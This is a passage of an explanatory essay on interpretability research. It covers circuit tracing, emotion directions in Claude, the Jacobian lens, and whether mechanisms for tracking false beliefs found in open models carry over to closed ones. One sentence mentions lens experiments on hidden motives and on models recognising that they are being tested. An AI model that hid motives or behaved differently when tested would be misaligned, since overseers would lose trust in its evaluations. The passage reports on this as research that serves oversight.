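Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude, but they can test the method on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version for open-weight models. When Goodfire, an interpretability company, built its own replacement model, the best version reached 59% token accuracy, in line with Anthropic's results. The tracing method covers the remaining differences between the replacement and the original model with error terms that nobody can interpret. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for examining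 the internals of its open-weight Gemma 3 models. These tools make more experiments possible, but they do not give outsiders access to Gemini's internals.

### Emotions and unspoken words

Anthropic's work on emotions comes closer to social inference. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. They calculated a direction for each emotion by averaging the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracting the average across all the emotions.

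These directions also responded to messages that implied a feeling without naming it, such as one from a user who had forgotten a parent's birthday. They affected the model's choices too. The researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and rated each activity from those choices, as chess players are rated from their games. Steering with the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

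Inferring a feeling from someone's situation is a kind of social inference, but these directions do not by themselves encode whose feeling it is. They represent whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, and the model can identify who feels it by attending to earlier tokens. The directions somewhat resemble the store that Steele and colleagues found, which holds a colour but not whether it is a belief or a fact. Whether models handle feelings and beliefs in similar ways is an open question.

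In July 2026 Anthropic described another tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates which words the activations in a layer are disposed to make the model say, now or later. To do this, researchers calculate how a small change to the running vector h in layer ℓ at token t would change the final running vector at the same token or a later one, t′:

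J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Researchers average over token positions and a thousand prompts, then use the model's output matrix to turn the result into scores for words. With this method, called a lens, they found, for instance, that a Claude model had detected a bug in code it was reading.

When the researchers suppressed the representations that the lens reads, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. So these representations seem to matter for reasoning, but the lens doesn't capture most of the model's features. It also works only for single-token concepts unless researchers extend it, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

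Researchers could use the lens to study how Claude handles false beliefs. They could check whether it shows "basket" or a word such as "unaware" while Claude reads about Sally, before the question is asked, and whether suppressing that word changes the answer. The experiments that Anthropic highlights cover other topics, including hidden motives and whether a model recognises that it is being tested. As of early December 2026, no laboratory appears to have published an account of how a leading closed model works out that someone is mistaken.

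### Better tools and newer models

Optimists can point out that different companies' models have turned out to use similar steps. If a leading closed model also uses lookbacks, its developer can build on existing research. Larger models may be easier to compare, since the attention heads Trott studied were more alike in their timing in larger models than in smaller ones. The tools are also improving, and AI systems such as Mechanist can now run some of the experiments.

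Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in a 2020 paper, which Trott quotes, that if networks share most of their parts, researchers could build something like a periodic table of those parts and use it for every new model. Otherwise, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

Pessimists can reply that the models keep changing. Steele and colleagues published their account of Qwen2.5 in July 2026, nearly two years after Alibaba released it. Anthropic published its account of Claude 3.5 Haiku five months after release, but covered only selected examples. Companies have also trained new models to reason at length and use tools, so these models differ from earlier ones in more than size. Even within OLMo 2, the best short description of how a model answers belief questions differed between the 13-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter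 versions.

Faster automated analysis might make it less important for findings to carry over from one model to another, because researchers could study every new model from scratch. Trott replies that they would still need a theory of how models resemble each other to make sense of the results. An automated system would also still need access to each model it analyzed.

Researchers found the same steps for simple retrieval in models of very different sizes, which suggests that explanations drawn from open models also apply to the largest ones. There is hardly any evidence about conversation and long written reasoning, so it would be unwise to assume that the explanations hold there.

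A laboratory could test this by committing to predictions before it examined its next model. It might predict that copying the running vector from the tea story would make the model answer "beer" if done in the middle layers and "tea" if done in later ones. It could run the test with written reasoning switched off, then on, and repeat it with a conversation instead of the story. Outsiders could do the same with successive generations of an open-weight family. If the predictions held for several new models without a fresh search for the mechanism, the optimists would be right about that part of the ability. If researchers had to find a new explanation each time, they could infer little about the next closed model from open ones.
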